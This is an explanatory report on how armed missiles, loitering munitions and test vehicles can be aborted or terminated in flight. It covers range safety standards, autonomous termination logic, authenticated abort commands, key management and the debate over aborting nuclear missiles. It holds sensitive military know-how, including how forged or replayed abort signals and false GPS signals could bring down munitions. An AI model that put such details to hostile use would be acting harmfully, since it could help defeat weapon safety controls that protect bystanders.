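The Tomahawk is a US cruise missile that carries a 1,000-pound-class warhead about 1,600 km, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021). The Block IV version entered service in 2004 with a two-way satellite link. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Tomahawk* (2025), controllers can redirect it in flight to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates. It can also loiter over an area, and its maker, RTX, says it can do so for hours. A planner who wants a way to call off the strike could make one of the 15 alternates an empty stretch of sea.

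Lieutenant Byrnes, a strike officer on the destroyer that tested the new control system, described the controllers' options for the U.S. Naval Institute (2005). They can request a status report or a picture, switch the missile to a pre-planned alternative, send it a newly planned route, or give it new coordinates. None of these orders returns the missile or destroys it in the air, so aborting a Block IV in practice means holding or diverting it. Sending new coordinates suits urgent cases, but the missile then flies straight to them without regard for terrain or airspace limits, and could hit a hillside before it reaches the safe point. Byrnes also describes no order that disarms the warhead, so the new impact point has to be a place where an explosion does no harm.

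In a 2015 test, a Tomahawk launched from USS Gridley photographed its surroundings, sent the picture to headquarters and entered a holding pattern. Controllers in Bahrain then redirected it to a new aim point on San Nicolas Island, off California, and it hit the target, Aerospace Testing International reports. Holding and diverting can work with the controller on another continent, but a test on a friendly range is weak evidence of how well the link would work under jamming.

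The Navy has also recovered Tomahawks intact. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk Test a Success* describes a missile that flew 564 nautical miles from a submarine to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and came down by parachute for reuse. But that missile carried a parachute system and flew to a prepared site, and a missile on its way to a target in hostile territory has no such site.

#### The Switchblade's wave-off

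The Switchblade 600 is a 15 kg loitering munition made by AeroVironment. Its "wave-off" feature lets operators abort if they see non-combatants near the target, then attack the same target or another one. The newer models in *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (ASDNews, 2025) keep the feature. The company's announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), says operators can abort "at any time". *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* (Defense Advancement) says, more cautiously, "within seconds of impact". A buyer should replace both phrases with a number of seconds and test it, because the munition covers about 51 metres per second at its top speed of 185 km/h (AeroVironment data sheet, 2024).

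A wave-off only postpones the choice of end state. The data sheet lists an endurance of 40 minutes or more from launch, and if no other target is found, the crew needs somewhere to send the munition before the battery runs out.

#### Missiles that nobody can stop

Earlier Tomahawks, which Byrnes calls "fire-and-forget" weapons, had no equivalent of these orders. A missile could abandon its mission if it calculated too low a chance of destroying the target, but controllers could not redirect it after launch. A long flight took more than an hour. If a ceasefire had begun ten minutes after launch, the crew could not have called off the strike.

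A "fire and forget" weapon may still accept orders after launch, because the label means only that the crew doesn't have to guide it. Kongsberg (2023) uses the label for its NSM-AL, a missile whose seeker finds, classifies and homes in on targets by itself. The same company's Joint Strike Missile has a two-way data link that, according to Airforce Technology, allows retargeting and "mission abort" in flight. The term "mission abort" could mean a dive into the sea or a flight to another target, so buyers should ask for the full list of orders that a missile accepts after launch and the end state that each order produces.

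### One mission, phase by phase

The right end state changes during a flight. For example, a drone with a built-in warhead might be due to hit its target 60 minutes after launch. The figures here are invented, but the speeds are close to the Switchblade's.

The drone cruises at 120 km/h, and its battery lasts 70 minutes at that speed. The search area is 30 km away, so the flight there takes 15 minutes. The drone needs five minutes of battery in reserve for landing. The safe impact point is a dry lake bed two minutes' flight from the search area. At minute 58 the drone begins a six-kilometre attack run at 180 km/h, mostly at a height of 150 metres. The times below start when the drone acts on an order, so they exclude the operator's reaction time and the radio delay.

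| Phase | Required end state | Fallback | Last moment for the required state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit, minutes 0–15 | Returned | Disarmed and crashed beside the route, away from villages | Available throughout |
| Search, minutes 15–50 | Holding, then returned | Disarmed and crashed on empty ground in the search area | Minute 50, when the battery no longer covers the way home |
| Late search, minutes 50–58 | Holding, then disarmed and diverted to the lake bed | Disarmed and crashed on empty ground in the search area | Minute 68, if the drone is still holding |
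| Attack run, from minute 58 to 3 seconds before impact | Attack broken off, then disarmed and diverted | Crashed short of the target until 10 seconds before impact, then disarmed | 3 seconds before impact, the least time the drone needs to pull away |
| Last 3 seconds | Disarmed | None | Half a second before impact, the time the safe-and-arm device needs. After that, no end state can be reached |

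After minute 50, in the middle of the search, the drone can no longer return, and nothing visible marks the change. The operator's display should therefore count down to that minute, so that the crew deliberately chooses whether to bring the drone home or give up that option.

Terminating the flight late in the attack run may not protect the people at the target. A drone that loses power at 150 metres takes about five and a half seconds to fall, and at 180 km/h it could travel up to 280 metres further in that time. If the crew terminates the flight ten seconds before impact, the wreck lands at least 200 metres short, but if they do so five seconds before, it could land on the people they wanted to spare. By then only a turn or a climb will make the drone miss, and both depend on flight control. If a learned policy controls the flight and has failed, disarming is the only useful end state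 left. That is a good reason to fit a disarming function even on a munition that already has a termination system, and to keep the policy out of the disarming circuit.

### Sea and ground vehicles

Stopping dead can be a hazardous end state even for boats and ground vehicles, which don't fall out of the sky when they stop. An unpowered boat drifts with the wind and current, perhaps into a shipping lane at night, and with explosives on board it amounts to a floating mine. Depending on its buoyancy, an underwater vehicle that loses power may rise beneath a passing ship or sink and leave its warhead on the seabed. A ground robot that stops on a bridge blocks everyone behind it, and an enemy can tow it away and take its gun.

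A better requirement is for an armed boat to disarm, switch on its lights, and hold position or anchor clear of traffic. A ground vehicle should make its weapon safe and pull off the road before it brakes. These controlled stops depend on steering and navigation so, like a recall, they need a simpler backup. On a ground vehicle, this can be a spring-applied brake that engages when the power fails and doesn't rely on the vehicle's software.

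## Build a termination system that works when everything else fails

A spring-applied brake can stop a ground robot whatever its software is doing. Aircraft and missiles need more equipment to be stopped independently of their software, and US test ranges specify that equipment part by part. Their common standard, which the Range Commanders Council last revised in June 2025, has three levels of obligation. The plain text is mandatory. The boxed text describes detailed solutions that a project must use unless the range's safety office accepts an alternative that meets the same requirement. The notes are only advice. Anyone who copies a rule into a weapon's specification should check which level it comes from.

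### From the console to the charge

A terminate command starts at the range safety console in the launch control centre. The console shows the signal strength at each termination receiver on the vehicle, the voltage and temperature of each battery, and whether each arming device is safe or armed. The Range Commanders Council also requires the console's screens to show that new data are still arriving, because a frozen display can look like a working one. The range's own safety staff control the console, and the team that owns the vehicle may not activate the termination system without their approval, so the decision does not rest with the people who would lose the vehicle.

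US launch regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, define the ground part of the chain to include the activation switches, the transmitters and antennas, all the equipment and software in between, and support such as electrical power and air conditioning. A transmitter that shuts down because its room overheats can cause a missed abort, just as a broken receiver can.

US ranges usually send the termination signal at 421, 425 or 428 MHz. A tumbling missile can turn any side towards the transmitter, so the signal must arrive with about 16 times the power the receiver needs (a margin of 12 decibels) across 95 per cent of all directions around the vehicle. Engineers must also assume that a solid-fuel rocket's exhaust plume cuts the signal to a hundredth of its strength or less within 20 degrees of the tail.

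The onboard receiver turns the signal into one of a few commands. The standard type recognises combinations of tones, labelled A, B and C here. Tones A and C together mean "arm". If C then stops and B begins, the receiver outputs "terminate". It must ignore a terminate command that doesn't follow an arm command, as well as wrong combinations, radio noise and its own power going on and off. A tone receiver has 25 milliseconds to respond to a complete command, and newer receivers that use digital messages have one millisecond. The frequencies and the tone logic are public, so a tone receiver offers no protection against forgery, and a weapon would need encrypted or otherwise authenticated commands.

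The receiver's output goes to the safe-and-arm device. On a termination system, this device has a barrier in the explosive chain and a gap in the firing circuit, and in its safe position it also short-circuits the detonator. The crew normally has to arm it before arming the engine's ignition, so that no vehicle leaves the ground with an unarmed termination system. The arm command sent by radio is a separate step inside the receiver. The safe-and-arm device must still work after a 1.8-metre fall onto a steel plate, and it must not go off after a 12-metre fall.

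Some vehicles, such as unpowered guided bombs, may arm the termination system after release to keep the launch crew away from armed explosives. Arming may then depend on at most three separate events, such as separation from the launcher. A vehicle system whose failure could prevent arming, such as the guidance computer, may supply any of these events only if it meets the same standard as the termination equipment.

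The last part of the chain is a charge, a valve or a control surface:

- With a charge, the detonation travels along an explosive line and breaks open the rocket motor or fuel tank. If the range approves a single charge instead of two, separate detonators must be able to set it off from either end.
- With valves, both the fuel line and the oxidiser line need at least one. Each valve must be able to stop the thrust by itself, which works because neither liquid burns in the engine without the other.
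- With a control surface, an actuator upsets the flight, and the crew must test the movement on the assembled vehicle beforehand.

The Range Commanders Council requires engineers to specify the delay between the command and the termination action, and the delay must be repeatable. According to a note in the standard, most ranges accept up to 250 milliseconds. In that time a Switchblade at top speed covers about 13 metres, and a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 250 metres. Safety staff have to add the delays in tracking, displays, human reaction and transmission before they can work out how close a vehicle may come to a town. A slow termination system therefore shrinks the area where the vehicle can fly.

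### The rules behind the hardware

Termination must be irrevocable because a vehicle that needs it may have a faulty computer. If that computer could reopen a fuel valve, the vehicle might fly on in an unplanned direction. An irrevocable termination system can't also serve as a wave-off, so a munition that should be able to break off and attack again needs a separate function for that.

No single failure may block termination. Ranges usually require two complete sets of equipment, with separate cables and connectors, mounted as far apart as possible. Both sets may share a passive part such as an antenna. The rule for false aborts is weaker. A single failure must not trigger the system where that would endanger people, but a project may formally accept one that would only destroy the vehicle. An army might not accept that risk if the vehicle is an interceptor on its way to an incoming missile.

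The same priority explains a ban on fuses that could disable the system in flight. A fuse protects equipment by cutting its power, but a termination system only has to work long enough to destroy its vehicle.

Separate power addresses the fault that kept the Snark's destruct system from destroying the missile in 1956. A project must give each set of equipment its own power source and keep the primary sources independent of the vehicle's other systems. If a project uses the vehicle's generator, it must add a backup with twice the capacity needed to end the flight.

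The termination system must keep working if any other vehicle system fails, not just the power supply. It may share connections with other systems for arming, telemetry or engine shutdown, but any other shared connection needs specific approval. To share a component, a project must show that doing so won't make termination less reliable. For instance, a project may use the engine's own fuel valves for termination, but it must electrically isolate the termination control circuit from the engine's.

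A vehicle may start to break up before anyone can send a command. The Range Commanders Council requires an analysis of where and when breakup is most likely, including the effects of a jammed engine nozzle and of stages that separate out of sequence. For the early part of the flight, engineers calculate the aerodynamic loads at least every five seconds. They use the results to place the termination equipment where it will survive longest. If a rocket stage could come loose and reach a protected area, it needs either a complete command system or an automatic one that senses the separation and ends its flight.

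#### Software

Duplicating the hardware doesn't protect against a software error, because both copies of the program contain the same error. The standard therefore requires a design in which no single software failure can disable both sets of equipment or trigger them by accident.

It also bans hidden features and "backdoor" capabilities, and requires every feature to be documented. A forgotten test mode could block a terminate command, and testers who didn't know about it would have no reason to look for it. Autonomous termination units are also prohibited from keeping flight-simulation software in memory once they are ready to fly.

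People other than the developers must verify and validate the software by checking it against the requirements and testing whether it does its job. They must finish before formal production and repeat the process after any later change. The analysis must include errors that begin in the hardware, such as a single flipped bit in memory, a clock that runs fast, a flood of random data or a voltage slightly too low for the processor. Each retraining of a learned model in a termination system would count as a change and need new validation, which is one practical reason to keep such models out of it.

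### When the vehicle can fly itself

A remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot depends on its operator to stay in the air, and the standard requires it to fall within the evacuated area if the control signal stops. An autopilot keeps the aircraft stable without an operator, so a runaway can keep flying until its fuel runs out, as the Hellcat did in 1956.

Remotely piloted vehicles with an autopilot need a termination path that is independent of the link used to fly them, which the Range Commanders Council calls the "tactical command-control system". If there is only one independent path, the tactical link must also be able to carry a terminate command, and the two together count as the required redundancy. The independent path is primary and takes priority over the tactical link, which must not be able to override it or make it fail.

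The termination system must take priority when it conflicts with the flight computer. If the independent receiver has closed the fuel valve while the flight computer is commanding a climb, following an operator's last instruction, the valve must stay closed. An engineer can ensure this by giving the independent system its own cut-off valve, with no wire through which the flight computer could open it. The designer must also prevent less obvious interference, such as a short circuit in the control equipment draining the termination battery.

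The tactical link's termination parts must also pass qualification tests, but not at the extra stress levels that the primary equipment must withstand. This makes it easier to use a data link that the vehicle already carries. Crewed aircraft converted into targets may instead carry two independent termination paths, in which case the tactical link needs no terminate command.

Autonomously piloted vehicles must have a dedicated termination uplink as one of their redundant ways to end a flight, so that someone on the ground can stop a vehicle even if nobody is flying it. If a vehicle loses that uplink, it must still remain within the evacuated area.

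These rules depend on how the vehicle flies, while Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A missile that flies itself to a radar chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous under the directive, but a range could reasonably treat it as autonomously piloted. The range would classify a munition steered by a learned policy the same way, whatever its targeting mode.

On a Mini Harpy with an operator in control, the existing data link could be the secondary path. Under the default rules, the primary path would need a separate receiver with its own battery and a direct connection to a motor cut-off. The wave-off would stay on the data link, because the munition needs its flight computer to climb and circle again.

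All of this is boxed text, so a range may accept a different design. The plain text above it requires only a termination system that "provides the control needed to protect the public" if the vehicle fails. A military buyer who cites the standard without copying the detailed rules may therefore receive a design with no dedicated uplink.

### How an autonomous termination system decides

An autonomous flight termination system (AFTS) does on board what the safety officer and the transmitter do from the ground. It doesn't depend on a radio command or a person's reaction time, which helps when a vehicle is fast or far away. It works in five steps.

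1. **Rules.** Before the flight, engineers turn the safety limits into a file called the mission data load. It contains the flight-specific rules, such as the boundaries that the vehicle must not threaten. The range approves the logic, and the unit checks that the file has loaded without errors.
2. **Tracking.** At least two independent sources, typically a GPS receiver and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation, supply the vehicle's position and velocity.
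3. **Validity.** The unit continuously checks whether each source is fit to use. Warning signs include a sudden jump in position, or a GPS receiver that is extrapolating from old data. If the vehicle's guidance system shares the inertial unit, an independent source must confirm the unit's data after every critical event, for example a heavy shock.
4. **Comparison.** The unit compares the valid data with the rules. It looks for a turn towards a boundary, a rocket that climbs straight up when it should tilt, or erratic flight. GPS data can reveal tumbling because the predicted impact point stops moving.
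5. **Output.** If a rule is broken, the unit must send a terminate signal to the arming and firing equipment within 250 milliseconds.

Engineers often call the treatment of conflicting sources "voting", but the majority does not decide here:

| What the tracking data show | What the unit must do |
|---|---|
| The valid sources disagree, but none shows a broken rule | Continue the flight |
| One valid source shows a broken rule and another shows a normal flight | End the flight |
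| One source has failed and another is still adequate | Continue with the remaining source |
| No adequate source is left | End the flight before the vehicle could endanger a protected area |

The last case requires a timer. If a vehicle is 20 km from the nearest protected area and can't exceed 500 metres per second, it needs at least 40 seconds to get there. The unit can wait that long for the tracking data to return, minus the time the termination system takes to act. Ranges call this interval the "green time".

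A vehicle usually carries more than one of these units, and each broadcasts whether it is healthy. A unit that detects its own failure withdraws if another healthy unit remains and otherwise ends the flight. For space launches, the safe response to a software failure also depends on the phase of flight. A failure before launch should disable the termination system, because people may be working beside the rocket. A failure between launch and orbit should end the flight, and one after reaching orbit should disable the system.

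#### Why ranges accept this autonomy

An autonomous flight termination system (AFTS) can destroy a vehicle without human approval, and even launch ranges that are otherwise extremely cautious allow it. People set its rules before launch, and it uses a few measured quantities to decide only whether to end the flight. Engineers can therefore test every decision rule. They run large numbers of simulated flights with small random variations to check that the unit never misses a violation and never ends a normal flight. After the final end-to-end test on the vehicle, nobody may reload or reconfigure the unit without repeating the test, except for late updates such as wind data. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* page lists documents that include a timeline and template test cases for a validation campaign devoted to the mission data load.

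The Range Commanders Council allows an AFTS to supplement a command system, but to replace one, the AFTS needs specific approval for the mission, the vehicle and the range. Even a perfect decision rule needs correct position data, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, counts tracking and telemetry as part of a flight safety system alongside the termination equipment in guidance printed in the Federal Register (2025).

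The most important reason, though, is that the unit's possible errors are not equally harmful. Over an evacuated sea area, a false abort destroys a vehicle, while a missed one may kill people, so the rules can favour ending the flight. When a weapon decides whether to attack, there is no comparably harmless error for the rules to favour.

An autonomous flight termination system (AFTS) on a weapon could enforce the time and area limits in Directive 3000.09 without involving the learned policy. But like other built-in limits, it would not help in the case of the school bus on the hilltop.

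### Starship's late break-up

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket kept flying after its AFTS correctly issued a destruct command. The rocket had deviated from its expected path during its first orbital test flight from Boca Chica, Texas, and broke up only after "an unexpected delay", the FAA (2023) wrote in a letter to the company. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay at almost a minute, far longer than the company had expected, Fortune (2023) reported.

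That is around 200 times the 250 milliseconds most ranges accept, but the ranges' limit covers only the time until the termination action, such as the firing of a charge, while the delay reported for Starship runs until the break-up. The FAA's letter does not specify whether the charges fired late or fired on time and did too little damage. The repair depends on which happened, because a late signal calls for work on the electronics, while too little damage calls for stronger or better-placed charges.

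SpaceX investigated under FAA oversight, and the final report listed 63 corrective actions. Most of the actions the FAA named concerned other problems, such as leaks, fires and the failed launch pad foundation. It also named more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the autonomous termination system, and stricter control of design changes. The licence had covered only one launch, and the FAA (2023) announced that SpaceX would have to complete every action that affected public safety and obtain a modified licence before launching again. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX said it had since made the termination system more reliable.

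A weapon's requirement should therefore set a time limit for reaching the end state as well as for the signal. A terminated munition could count as having reached that state once its motor is off and it is falling inside the permitted area. A Mini Harpy flying at 200 knots would travel about 6 km during a one-minute delay.

### What could go into combat

A weapon designer may object that this equipment is needed only for testing. A test missile can carry it in the space where a combat round has its warhead, and the army can leave it out once the weapon enters service. The range standard doesn't prevent this, because the Range Commanders Council applies it only where a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system, and only for the part of the flight that the range is responsible for.

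The practical drawbacks vary greatly between weapons. Suppose a second receiver with its battery, antenna and wiring weighs one kilogram. That would hardly matter on a Tomahawk. On the 50 kg Mini Harpy, it would be 2 per cent of the total weight and equal to a seventh of the warhead's weight. On the 15 kg Switchblade 600, it would be almost 7 per cent of the total weight.

Testing may cost more than the parts. A maker can spread the cost of qualifying a design over thousands of munitions, but the range rules also require every electronic box to go through at least ten burn-in temperature cycles and eight acceptance cycles, plus vibration tests. Those costs recur with each unit, so they could be easier to justify for a reusable armed drone than for a munition that flies once.

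The risk of capture is a reason both for and against a termination system. An enemy who recovers a munition can study its termination receiver and may learn how to bring down others. But if a munition has no way to destroy itself, it may land intact, and the enemy can study that too. Coalition aircraft had to destroy the wreck of a Reaper for that reason after it crashed in Syria in 2016.

A range can place transmitters along the route and keep a strong signal on the vehicle throughout, but an army can't count on that 100 km inside hostile territory. It also can't copy the range's AFTS rules unchanged. Those rules end the flight if a single valid source shows a violation, so an enemy could bring down every munition in the area with a convincing false GPS signal.

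The objection is still too broad, because some fielded weapons already have part of what is needed. The older Harpy destroys itself if it finds no target, and operators can wave off the Switchblade. The range standard also allows some flexibility. Tactical vehicles may not need physically separate duplicates, and ranges can approve combined equipment for small vehicles case by case. If termination uses no explosives and doesn't endanger people, the system may not need its own safe-and-arm device.

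| Range equipment or rule | Problem in combat | What a weapon could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated receiver and battery | Weight, cost, forged commands | One small set, with authenticated commands |
| Two physically separate sets | Weight and space | One independent path, with the data link as the second |
| Destruct charge | Handling risk, scattered debris | A motor cut-off and the warhead's own safe-and-arm device |
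| Continuous telemetry | Transmissions can reveal the weapon's position | A short status message after an abort |
| AFTS with GPS | Jamming and false signals | Time and area limits, with tracking suited to jamming |
| Priority over the flight computer | Almost none | The whole rule |
| Documented, independently checked software | Cost at the design stage | The whole rule, which is easier to meet if the program is small |

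The rules that interfere least with combat use are also the ones that matter most for a learned policy. Separate power, a direct path to the cut-off and priority over the flight computer are mostly wiring decisions, and they add little weight if the designer makes them early. A program office should therefore ask for them in the production design from the start. If the contractor builds the termination system as a removable test kit, the tests will show that the kit can stop the weapon, but the army will field the weapon without it.

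The smallest munitions may be unable to carry even a second receiver. They could still carry a timer with its own power supply that cuts the motor and disarms the warhead after a set number of minutes. A timer can't respond if a bus appears or a ceasefire begins, but it needs no radio link, and an enemy can't trigger it with a forged command.

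## Make sure only the right people can send the abort

An enemy can try to forge the abort order for any weapon that accepts one by radio. A successful forgery is a cheap defence because it takes a transmitter instead of an interceptor, and it may work on every munition that shares the same code. The receiver therefore has to reject forged orders while still accepting a genuine one that arrives faint and garbled.

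### Missed aborts against false aborts

A munition with two receivers illustrates the trade-off between missed and false aborts. Suppose each receiver misses one genuine order in 100 and detects an order that wasn't sent on one flight in 1,000, and that these errors are independent. If either receiver can stop the munition alone, one genuine order in 10,000 fails, but about two flights in 1,000 end in a false abort. If both must agree, false aborts drop to one flight in a million, but about two genuine orders in 100 fail.

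The Range Commanders Council allows either receiver alone to carry out a terminate command. For automatic termination after a loss of signal, a project may connect the receivers so that neither acts until both have detected a fault. For the command system on the ground, US launch regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require that no single failure stop the system from working or make it transmit an unwanted termination message.

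The harm from a false abort depends on the vehicle. On a crewed rocket, it could kill astronauts, and NASA's *Safety Considerations when Repurposing Commercially Available Flight Termination Systems* (2023) lists crew safety as an added consideration for engineers who move a termination system to such a rocket. For a weapon, the harm also depends on what the order makes it do. A forged wave-off wastes a few minutes of battery, a forged termination destroys the munition, and a forged recall could bring a live warhead back over the weapon's own crew. A specification should therefore set separate limits on both kinds of error for each order the weapon accepts.

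### From tones to encrypted messages

The older range receivers respond to publicly known combinations of audio tones. In the Range Commanders Council's example for five vehicles, each vehicle has its own pair of tones for "arm", but all five share the same pair for "terminate". The separate arm tones help prevent a safety officer from destroying the wrong vehicle, but they don't prevent forgery.

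A later type, the "high-alphabet" receiver, responds to a pattern of eleven characters made from tones. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, a NASA presentation (Tow, 2011), calls it "secure but not encrypted". The pattern is hard to guess, but an eavesdropper who records it could replay it until the range changes it. The Range Commanders Council deleted the sections on high-alphabet receivers from its standard in 2025.

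US ranges began encrypting their commands because of accidents, not enemy attacks. Tow lists the March 1999 loss of a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, as an "inadvertent termination". The Air Force then ordered a study of encrypted destruct links, and NASA's inspector general recommended exploring a cheap, light way to secure them. The Strategic Target System, a target rocket, had another inadvertent termination in November 2001.

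The result was the Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS), which sends encrypted digital messages with error correction. Engineers tried prototypes on an F-15B and later demonstrated the system on an air-to-air missile. Production equipment first flew on 9 July 2010, on the drone Global Observer. By March 2011 the system had supported about 40 ground tests and 40 flight tests without a failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because 40 such flights only rule out a failure rate above about 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and nobody was trying to forge or jam the commands. Honeywell now sells an EFTS receiver, the *EFTR80-1*, for missiles, space launchers, drones and targets.

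EFTS uses a cipher called Triple DES, which applies a 1970s encryption method three times. The US standards institute NIST has not allowed it for new encryption since the end of 2023. A new weapon can copy the design of EFTS but should use a current cipher, such as AES.

### How a receiver recognises a genuine order

A *message authentication code* proves that nobody has altered a message. Encryption hides a message from anyone who lacks the key, but doesn't by itself prove this. The crew's equipment puts the order and a secret key through a formula that produces a short number, called a tag, and sends the order and the tag together. The munition, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation on the order it received and obeys only if the tags match. If an enemy changes "munition 17" to "munition 18", the tag no longer matches, and the enemy can't work out the right one without the key.

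Civil space agencies have studied the same tools. *Practical Evaluation of Cryptographic Configurations for Packet TM/TC* (Adelsbach, Harpes and colleagues, 2007) discusses how to evaluate combinations of encryption and authentication codes for spacecraft links. For an abort, authentication matters more than secrecy, because an enemy gains little from knowing that a crew has aborted one munition's attack but a great deal from being able to forge the command.

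A tag doesn't prevent *replay*, in which an enemy records a genuine abort and transmits it later, because the recording includes the valid tag. To prevent replay, each order includes a number that goes up by one, and the munition accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. If order 8 gets lost, order 9 still works. A time stamp can also prevent replay, but a munition whose clock has drifted might reject a genuine abort. Using a new key for every flight makes recordings from earlier tests and missions useless.

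An order that reverses an abort, such as "resume" or "re-arm", should meet the standard for authorising an attack, not the easier one for stopping it, because someone who forges it restarts an attack that the crew has stopped.

### Two illustrative calculations

The figures in these two examples are invented, but they show how designers can weigh the two errors.

**Guessing the tag.** A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. An enemy who sends forged aborts with random tags 100 times a second for an hour makes 360,000 tries. The chance that one succeeds is 360,000 divided by 4.3 billion, or about one in 12,000. The example requirements drawn from Directive 3000.09 allowed one false abort in 1,000 flights, so this attack would use up about a twelfth of the allowance. The same attack on each of 100 munitions with separate keys would have almost a 1 per cent chance of stopping at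 least one. A 64-bit tag reduces the chance for a single munition to about one in 50 trillion.

A longer tag protects against forged messages more safely than a receiver that shuts down after 100 bad messages. The enemy could send 100 bad messages in one second to trigger the shutdown and block the genuine abort.

**Getting through noise.** If radio noise flips one bit in every 1,000, a 300-bit message has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of arriving intact. The munition rejects the other 26 per cent, because a single wrong bit makes the tag check fail. If the crew's equipment sends the order five times, at least one copy gets through 99.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.26⁵). An EFTS message nominally lasts 20 milliseconds, so five would take a tenth of a second, during which a Switchblade at top speed flies about five metres.

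Lengthening the tag from 32 to 64 bits makes the message 332 bits long. Each copy then arrives whole 72 per cent of the time, and at least one of five copies does so 99.8 per cent of the time. Sending a sixth copy more than makes up for the drop in reliability. In this example, much better protection against forgery adds only 20 milliseconds.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, as they do with random noise. Jamming can make them fail together, since a quarter-second burst could destroy all five. Leaving more time between copies helps, but the crew may not be able to wait.

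Error correction helps against scattered errors. The sender adds extra bits that let the receiver repair a few wrong bits before it checks the tag. *The Design and Development of the Prototype Enhanced Flight Termination System* covers the choice of a Reed–Solomon code for error correction and the choice of cipher. The Range Commanders Council requires EFTS receivers to get no more than one message in 10,000 wrong when the signal is within its specified limits.

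### Loading and guarding the keys

A munition with the wrong key rejects every genuine abort, even if its radio, battery and cut-off valve all work. This kind of clerical error may well be more likely than an enemy breaking the cipher. The crew should therefore send each munition a harmless authenticated test message before launch and check that the munition accepts it.

Weir (2025), in *Designing A User Experience UX for Encryption Key Loading*, describes several ways to load keys into a vehicle. In "remote management", another onboard system, perhaps the mission computer, sends the key over an internal data connection, often with the help of the main flight software. In "console" loading, the equipment prompts an operator to enter the key through a simple connection. Remote management is more convenient, but it has a serious drawback for an abort receiver because the key passes through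 software that the abort may later have to override. Loading the key through a direct connection to the receiver avoids this.

Keys also need custody from generation to destruction. The U.S. Navy's key management policy, *EKMS-1B*, describes a system that automates key generation, accounting, distribution and destruction. Its stated goal is to balance timely support for users against security and cost. For munitions, that balance mostly concerns how many of them share a key. One key for a whole batch is easy to load, but an enemy who recovers one unexploded munition and extracts the key could then stop the rest. Separate keys limit the loss to one munition but require more loading and create more chances for error. As a compromise, the launching unit can hold one master key and calculate each munition's key from it and the serial number. Each munition carries only its own key, so the master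 key stays with the unit, which has to guard it closely.

With a *digital signature*, the munition would not have to store a secret. The crew signs the abort with a private key, and the munition stores only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. However, a common kind of signature takes 512 bits, and adding it to the 300-bit message above would reduce the chance that a copy arrives intact from 74 to 44 per cent. Without error correction, at least one of five copies would then arrive intact only 95 per cent of the time. This may be acceptable for a Tomahawk an hour from its target, but less so for a loitering munition in its final dive.

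### Who may abort

Armed forces usually let more people stop an action than start one. On a US Army firing range, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire, but only the people in charge can let the firing begin. They do this because a needless stop usually wastes time or a munition, while a wrongful attack can't be undone. A bystander may also be the only person who can see the danger.

The same reasoning favours letting one operator abort a single munition. Suppose an operator is at the console and ready to act 95 times in 100. If two people must act together and each is independently ready that often, the order goes out only about 90 times in 100, so missed aborts roughly double. Two-person control makes sense for an order that stops a whole salvo, because otherwise one traitor or a stolen key could defeat an entire attack. The crew could still abort munitions one at a time while they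 find the second person.

| Order | Who could give it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wave off one munition | Any trained operator with a link to it | A mistake costs little, and delay can cost lives |
| Terminate one munition | One operator in the launching unit | A mistake costs one munition |
| Abort a whole salvo | Two people in different posts | A stolen key would defeat the whole attack |
| Resume or re-arm | Whoever may authorise the attack | The order restarts the use of force |

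In a coalition, a partner's soldiers may be closest to the hilltop and see the school bus before the launching crew does. They could radio the crew to ask for an abort, which keeps control in one place but adds a conversation when there may be only seconds to act. Or they could have their own abort key, which should differ from the launching unit's key. Anyone who shares an authentication key can send orders that appear to come from another holder, so nobody could later establish who stopped the attack. The launching unit could also limit the partner's key to one sector and a few hours, and cancel it without changing its own.

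Each additional person who holds an abort key gives an enemy another chance to steal one. If each of ten holders has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing their key during an operation, the chance that at least one key is lost is about 1 per cent. A commander may accept that risk for a munition attacking a radar, because more people can then prevent a mistake. For an interceptor protecting a city, a false abort could let a missile through, so almost as few people should have the authority to abort as to fire.

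### Nuclear missiles that nobody can stop

The United States decided against any abort for its operational nuclear missiles, which are the extreme case. Its test missiles can be destroyed from the ground, but operational Minuteman missiles don't carry the equipment for this. In November 2023, controllers ended the test flight of a Minuteman III over the Pacific after an anomaly, according to GPS Daily's *Minuteman III Test Launch Aborted Mid Flight Investigation Underway*.

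*Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) traces the decision to Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The command feared that the Soviet Union would find a way to blow up all the US missiles in flight. One of its early commanders, General Thomas Power, objected that a recall or destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds.

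The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that this fear no longer justified having no way to stop a missile launched by mistake. He pointed to a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to try to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon after an accident. Neither country could keep that promise for a US missile already in flight, because the United States had never installed the means to do so.

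#### Frankel's design

Sensors would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, the centre would send a destruct code through satellites to the missile or its warheads. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough, so the main costs would be the satellites and changes to the vehicles that carry the warheads.

The code would be a random 32-bit number stored in the missile. Even if the receiver allowed 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing it would be about one in 43 million. Espionage was the harder problem, so Frankel proposed storing the codes in separate places, where one theft would expose only part of the force, and splitting each code so that two or more centres had to combine their pieces. A code could also be split into, say, five pieces of which any three were enough, so that losing one centre wouldn't prevent an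 abort.

He added a "disable code" for cases where leaders had irrevocably decided to attack. It would switch off the destruct receiver for the rest of the flight, so a stolen destruct code would be useless.

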